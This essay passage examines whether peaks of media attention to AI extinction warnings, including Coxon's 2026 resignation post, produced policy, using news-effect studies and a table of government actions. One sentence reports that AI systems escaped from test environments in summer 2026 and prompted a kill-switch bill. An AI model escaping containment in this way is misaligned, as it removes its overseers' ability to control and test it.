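The clearest statement from a politician about credibility came in the week of Coxon's post, when a senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that anyone who brought "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". The same lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff the work. The warning evidently damaged Coxon's standing with this lawmaker without making them oppose action. The lawmaker spoke anonymously, which suggests that it was awkward to be openly sceptical that week.

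The *Challenger* launch is the nearest thing to a documented case of scorn overriding a warning. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather made the launch too dangerous, and their managers at first agreed. Then a NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April, and the managers gave way. The shuttle launched the next day, and all seven people aboard died. Price chose this example because the engineers were right, and meetings where an alarmed engineer was wrong tend to be forgotten. The case still shows how contempt can change a decision without anyone answering the argument.

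### Lost influence and the backlash of 2024

Coverage became more critical soon after the government action of autumn 2023. About a week after Biden's executive order, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argued that even if the people giving the warnings had acted in good faith, others were exploiting them. The OpenAI board crisis followed later that month, and much of the press blamed it on effective altruism.

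When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) declared that the argument inside the industry had ended. It reported that Altman's belief in releasing AI quickly had become the consensus, and that predictions of doom looked increasingly far-fetched as people got used to the limits of the chatbots they used.

The same article reported that companies had also sidelined the AI ethicists, although the harms they warned about had grown. Ridicule is therefore a doubtful explanation for the advocates' loss of influence, since their critics lost influence too. Both groups wanted companies to slow down or take more care when moving quickly was very profitable. The sidelining of the ethicists also counts slightly against the distraction theory, because attention to present harms should have recovered as interest in extinction faded. Both groups kept some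 influence in Washington.

The next low point came in late 2025, this time with officials dismissing the risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and people were talking about an AI bubble. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". AI's progress in 2026 has made those judgments look premature. Advocates lacked access to the White House more because of the 2024 election than because of media coverage.

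Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces a report for MIT Technology Review on how advocates were taking this, based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner. They were frustrated with policymakers but remained committed. Most thought dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had believed a year earlier, and Jeffrey Ladish was relieved to have more time. Stuart Russell objected that critics mocked advocates for a claim their case did not depend on, because it "isn't about imminence". Toner thought AGI would be an urgent problem even if it were 30 years away.

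The interviews are a good record of how prominent advocates felt, but they would miss anyone who had given up, such as a young researcher who chose another subject because friends had laughed at AI extinction risk.

### Changes of message

Advocates seem to talk about extinction less in some settings than they did in 2023. Freethink claims they replaced "human extinction" and "superintelligence" with more acceptable phrases about national security and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). It treats the new wording as a disguise for the same restrictive proposals.

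Advocates' spending provides some evidence of the change. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety since starting a programme in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that videos backed by such groups don't always discuss the direst forecasts. Some cover how quickly AI is improving or odd behaviour by existing systems. MIRI's daily news service also covers jobs and privacy.

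It is hard to say how much of this change in message is a response to mockery. Advocates also had polls and message tests showing that people care more about jobs and children than about extinction, and they needed allies who did not share their worst fears. Existing AI systems had also begun to misbehave in ways that made good examples. A campaign could reasonably change its message for any of these reasons, and it would be deceptive only if it hid what it wanted governments to do.

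The change was far from complete. Yudkowsky and Soares put "Everyone Dies" in the title of their book after more than two years of jokes about doomers, and Coxon and Hubinger reached the largest audience yet with similarly plain words.

### Publicity from hostile coverage

Mocking coverage also publicizes advocates and their views. In 2023, Peter Doocy's question about Yudkowsky's article made the White House press room laugh, but it also meant that reporters who might never have read the article heard its prediction that everyone would die. Thorne's piece reproduced Coxon's first post for readers who were unlikely to follow him. Pearl noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after he resigned.

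Editors also have a commercial reason to keep covering the subject, whatever they think of it. A *Guardian* journalist quoted by Freethink said in 2023 that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its article on best-case scenarios. Ridicule and warnings can therefore increase together, so a rise in mocking articles is not evidence that the public has lost interest.

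These examples don't show whether hostile coverage wins anyone over, because none includes a count of people who joined an organisation, gave money or changed their minds as a result. Testing this would require showing people a mocking article and a neutral one about the same warning, then comparing what they believed and whether they were willing to say it to a friend.

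## Whether the peaks produced policy

Advocates seek coverage and put up with ridicule because they expect governments to respond to the coverage. Most of the evidence that governments respond comes from other issues, where researchers could study thousands of decisions rather than a handful. This evidence suggests that coverage matters most when a decision is close and officials can make it without passing a law.

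### Disaster relief during the Olympics

Large disasters get more news coverage and more foreign aid than small ones, so coverage and aid would rise together even if coverage had no effect on aid. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, got around this problem by looking at news unrelated to the disasters. They checked whether each of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 had appeared on the American networks' evening news, and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance had sent relief. About 10 per cent made the news and 19 per cent received relief.

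They then measured how much other news was competing for airtime, using the dates of the Olympic Games and the length of each evening's top three stories. The Olympic schedule doesn't affect what earthquake victims need, so if disasters during the Games receive less relief, the most likely reason is that they got less television coverage. A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

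The effect of coverage on disaster relief varied widely. Eisensee and Strömberg think it raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average. For disasters that made the news only because little else was happening, they estimate about 68 points, although the margin of error allows a figure near 20. Coverage matters for disasters that fall between a catastrophic earthquake, which gets relief with or without television, and a small landslide, which usually gets none.

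This is strong evidence that news can change what a government does, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The relief office already had money and legal authority. An ambassador acting alone could declare a disaster, which in those years immediately released up to $25,000. The money went to people whose suffering had just been on television.

Anything a government does about extinction risk is preparation, because there are no victims to help. Voters seem to give little credit for preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though the paper estimates that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of later damage. If the same is true of AI, a politician who responds to a peak with sensible precautions can expect little credit.

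### News stories on random dates

Randomly choosing when news appears is a cleaner way to isolate its effect. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White spent almost five years persuading American news outlets to let them do this. Most of the 48 outlets that cooperated were small, and 33 took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, then randomly chose which week the articles would appear.

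In the weeks with articles, Americans wrote about 13,000 more Twitter posts on the policy area, equal to 63 per cent of a normal day's posts or about 10 per cent of a normal week's. The effect had almost disappeared by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 points towards the view the articles took, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

A few small outlets can therefore start a national conversation without a dramatic event, which is encouraging for people trying to draw attention to something that has not happened yet. Climate change was one of the 11 policy areas, but King and colleagues pooled them all, so the result doesn't show whether coverage of a distant danger has as much effect as coverage of a present one. They argue that governments take notice of public discussion, but they measured only what people wrote. Legislatures also usually need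 months to act, far longer than a burst of posts that fades within a week.

### Media storms and congressional hearings

Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, did measure a government response, though not by experiment. They sorted 31,034 front-page stories in *The New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006 by topic, then tested whether a topic's share of the front page over three months predicted its share of the next month's hearings. On average, each additional percentage point of the front page was associated with a 0.44-point larger share of the hearings.

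They expected the effect to be larger during media storms, which they identified with thresholds like those in Hardy's thesis (150 per cent growth and a fifth of the front page), and it was. Without a storm, each extra percentage point of coverage was associated with a 0.26-point larger share of hearings, and each recent month with a storm added 0.13 to that figure. But the model also subtracts 2.4 points from the predicted share for each of those months. A storm therefore raises a topic's predicted share of hearings above the ordinary level only if the topic has filled about 18 per cent of the front page for three months (2.4 ÷ 0.134).

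Extinction risk has probably not come near that level. If a burst of warnings raised its share of the front page from 1 to 5 per cent, the model would predict roughly one additional hearing a month, since Congress held about 117 a month in those years. That effect is small, but the warnings of spring 2023 could plausibly have produced it, since a Senate committee invited three signers of the extinction statement to testify that July.

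The relationship may not be entirely causal. Walgrave and colleagues found that hearings also lead to coverage, although the effect of coverage on hearings looked stronger, and they don't claim that the press has an influence independent of the events it reports. The media storms they studied included the Columbine school shooting, Hurricane Katrina and the collapse of Enron, all of which had already caused harm. Their model also explains only about 5 per cent of the variation over time within topics.

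Hearings are the easiest thing for Congress to produce, because one committee chair can usually arrange them. Laws are much harder to pass. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the private AI forums Senator Chuck Schumer organised in 2023 attracted more than 60 senators and led to a framework but no law, and that more than 150 AI bills failed in a single recent Congress.

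### The cases side by side

The table lists what governments did after each peak, along with the state and federal decisions of 2024 and 2025, when there was no peak. Days are counted from ChatGPT's release, the extinction statement, Sam Altman's dismissal, the book's American publication and Jacob Coxon's post.

| Peak | Government action | Days after | Already under way? | Binding? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
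| ChatGPT, November 2022 | European Parliament committees back duties for foundation models | 162 | Yes | Only through the final AI Act | Yes, in amended form |
| Open letters, spring 2023 | UK announces a safety summit | 8 | Partly | No | A single event |
| | US executive order | 153 | Yes | Yes | No, Trump revoked it |
| | UK AI Safety Institute | 155 | Yes, as a taskforce | No | Yes, under a new name |
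| OpenAI board crisis, November 2023 | Deal on the EU AI Act | 21 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No peak, 2024–2025 | California's SB 1047 | – | Since September 2023 | It would have been | No, Newsom vetoed it |
| | US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | – | Reply to a June proposal | No, but it left states free to act | So far |
| | California's SB 53 | – | Since January 2025 | Yes | So far |
| | New York's RAISE Act | – | Since March 2025 | Yes, from January 2027 | So far |
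| Bestseller, September 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | 13 | Very likely | No | Still a proposal |
| Coxon's post, September 2026 | Newsom's order on AI oversight | 10 | Yes, under an existing law | On state officials | Too early to tell |
| | Bill to ban superintelligence | 15 | Yes, its sponsor had announced it | No | Needs reintroducing in January |

A government action counts here as a result of media attention if it would probably not have happened, or not so soon, without that attention. The British summit is the clearest example. The institute's shift from building national capability to checking other people's models is another good candidate. Parliament probably wrote stricter duties for foundation models than it would have without ChatGPT, and Newsom's order sped up work that California had already planned. Nothing else in the table clearly qualifies.

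No peak led to a binding rule for companies unless officials were already working on it. Two of the binding laws that still stand, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, came when extinction risk was mostly out of the news.

The short gaps in the third column are weak evidence that the peaks produced policy. Suppose American, British and European governments together take two notable steps on AI a month, counting bills and announcements, and that these come at random. The chance of at least one step within 30 days of any given date is then 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent. We would therefore expect a step within a month of roughly four of the five peaks by chance, and the table shows exactly four. Two a month is not a high estimate, since House committees passed eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026 alone. Showing that a peak affected policy requires evidence that it changed a particular decision, which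 the dates can't provide.

### Four ways to read the table

Advocates usually hope that a peak opens a policy window. Britain in 2023 is the best example, because the government went in ten weeks from planning no new regulator to announcing a summit on AI safety. In Washington in September 2026, the window was brief. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the window was open. The next day, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators were almost immediately arguing again about how far to go. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

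The window lasted about a week and closed while the story was still growing. Amodei, Altman and Musk were talking about slowing down, and Sanders had yet to release his bill. The election calendar seems to have mattered more than any loss of interest. The News International credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. Seventeen days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. The word "reemerge" in the earlier headline suggests that the quarrel was older than the post. According to Stan, the draft included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models, and senators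 would have had reason to disagree about both at any time.

A more modest reading is that peaks speed up what officials are already doing. This fits most rows of the table, but it is hard to prove without knowing when officials would otherwise have acted. Newsom's order is the clearest example, since speed was its stated purpose. The EU deal is a weak example, because the 2024 European elections had already given the negotiators a deadline. Acceleration also cannot explain the British government's change of purpose, because the government was pursuing a different aim in March 2023.

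Critics of the campaigns sometimes warn that alarm provokes opposition, but AI companies seem to react to binding bills rather than frightening headlines. They lobbied hard against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act without any peak to react to, and the industry made its biggest push, for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, during a quiet period. Six days after Coxon's post, Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, described President Trump as having largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which put him in conflict with industry leaders as well as Congress. But Trump had been fighting state AI laws since 2025. A peak might still do some harm by leading a politician to take a public position that is awkward to abandon, and Trump's description of the danger as a hoax could turn out to be an example.

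Low media attention can also give interest groups more influence over policy. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, analysed 666 votes in the US House between 2005 and 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position if they had received money from groups on the other side, and the money had a larger effect when natural disasters or other events distracted the media from politics. SB 53 partly fits this pattern, since it passed in a quiet year and created no new liability for AI companies. The Senate's 99–1 vote doesn't fit, because Microsoft and Meta lost what they wanted most. However, Balles and colleagues measured attention to politics as a whole, which can be high even when a single issue gets little coverage.

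Finally, advances in AI may cause both the coverage and the laws. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the pause letter. In the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped from test environments, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with their kill-switch bill almost seven weeks before Coxon's post. The two peaks with no particular advance behind them, the OpenAI crisis and the book, were also followed by the least policy. On this view, warnings are mostly a reaction to events that governments would have responded to anyway.

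Advances in AI must explain much of the policy, but they can't explain the differences between governments. Britain and the United States faced the same models in 2023, yet the British government changed course within weeks while Congress passed nothing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, when people were talking about an AI bubble and White House advisers were saying that the doomers had been wrong. Acceleration and advances in AI together explain most of the cases in the table. The British summit is the main reason to think that peaks in attention sometimes do more than accelerate policy.

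### What decides whether a government uses a peak

Kingdon's model implies that a proposal should be ready before the attention arrives. The table supports this for rules that bind companies. The EU had a draft law before ChatGPT, California had an experts' report, and New York had a bill. But readiness was not enough. MIRI published a draft treaty with its book, and nothing came of it because no single legislature could enact it. In September 2026 Congress had at least six AI safety bills or drafts and passed none of them. As far as anyone has shown, Britain had no summit plan ready, and it didn't need one because a government can announce a summit without drafting a law.

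Timing is the more obvious explanation for the lack of legislation in September 2026, since the House had only four sitting days left before the election. But Congress sat for much of 2023 and still passed no general AI law. The fastest actions in the table needed no new legislation. Sunak announced a summit and Newsom signed an order under an existing law, much as an ambassador could release disaster relief with a signature. Biden's order also needed no vote, though it took longer to prepare. Such actions can be fragile, as Biden's order was, but the British institute survived a change of government.

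Advocates had allies inside government almost everywhere, so the presence of allies does little to explain why some peaks in attention produced policy and others didn't. The European Parliament had Benifei and Tudorache, the British taskforce had Paul Christiano, and California had Scott Wiener. In 2026 advocates had Lieu, Sanders, Hawley and Blumenthal, more allies in Congress than ever before, but got no federal law. Allies seem to shape what a government does once it has decided to act. They helped shape the British institute's work and, if the reporting about RAND is right, helped write the part of Biden's order on powerful models.

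Another condition fits the table better, namely whether anyone who could stop an action was determined to do so. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a milder bill a year later. France, Germany and Italy resisted rules for foundation models but eventually accepted a deal. In September 2026, several people could stop a federal bill, and some of them had bills of their own.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to bypass the Senate calendar on 29 September by asking for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a request that a single objection defeats. Warner's office said that Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026). Yet Cruz had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" three weeks earlier and told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated by the delay to his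 own bill. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had planned to use the same procedure for a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. Kennedy thought that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session too.

The condition is partly circular, because observers often learn who would block an action only when somebody blocks it. But it can be used to make a prediction about the next Congress, because Trump's opposition is already on record. A federal law that seriously restricts AI companies will need either Trump to change his mind or a two-thirds vote in both houses, however many people have read Coxon's post. A narrow law, such as one on incident reporting, has better prospects.

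### What so few cases cannot show

With only five peaks and at least four conditions that might matter, nobody can separate the effect of one condition from another. Even if each condition is either present or absent, four conditions make 16 combinations, most of which never occurred. The peaks also overlap. Parliament's vote on foundation models came after both ChatGPT and the pause letter, and the four warnings of spring 2023 were too close together to tell which of them influenced the British government. The list of actions is also biased, because people look harder for government decisions that followed a famous warning than for those that followed an obscure one.

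The quiet period of 2024 and 2025 is also an imperfect comparison, because the warnings of 2023 had shaped SB 1047, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, grew out of the defeat of the first. SB 53 may therefore be an effect of the 2023 peak that took more than two years to appear, in which case it is in the wrong row of the table. Effects on people's careers would take even longer to influence policy. Someone who read about Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and went to work on AI policy might only now be senior enough to draft a bill.

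Eisensee and Strömberg's method could in principle help. A researcher could compare warnings that appeared on crowded news days with those that appeared on quiet ones, and see which led to hearings or bills. But their estimate for borderline disasters had a standard error of 25 percentage points even with more than 5,000 disasters, and there have been perhaps a dozen prominent warnings about extinction since 2022. The researcher would also have to decide how long to wait for an effect. Coxon's post is so recent that the new Congress has not yet met.
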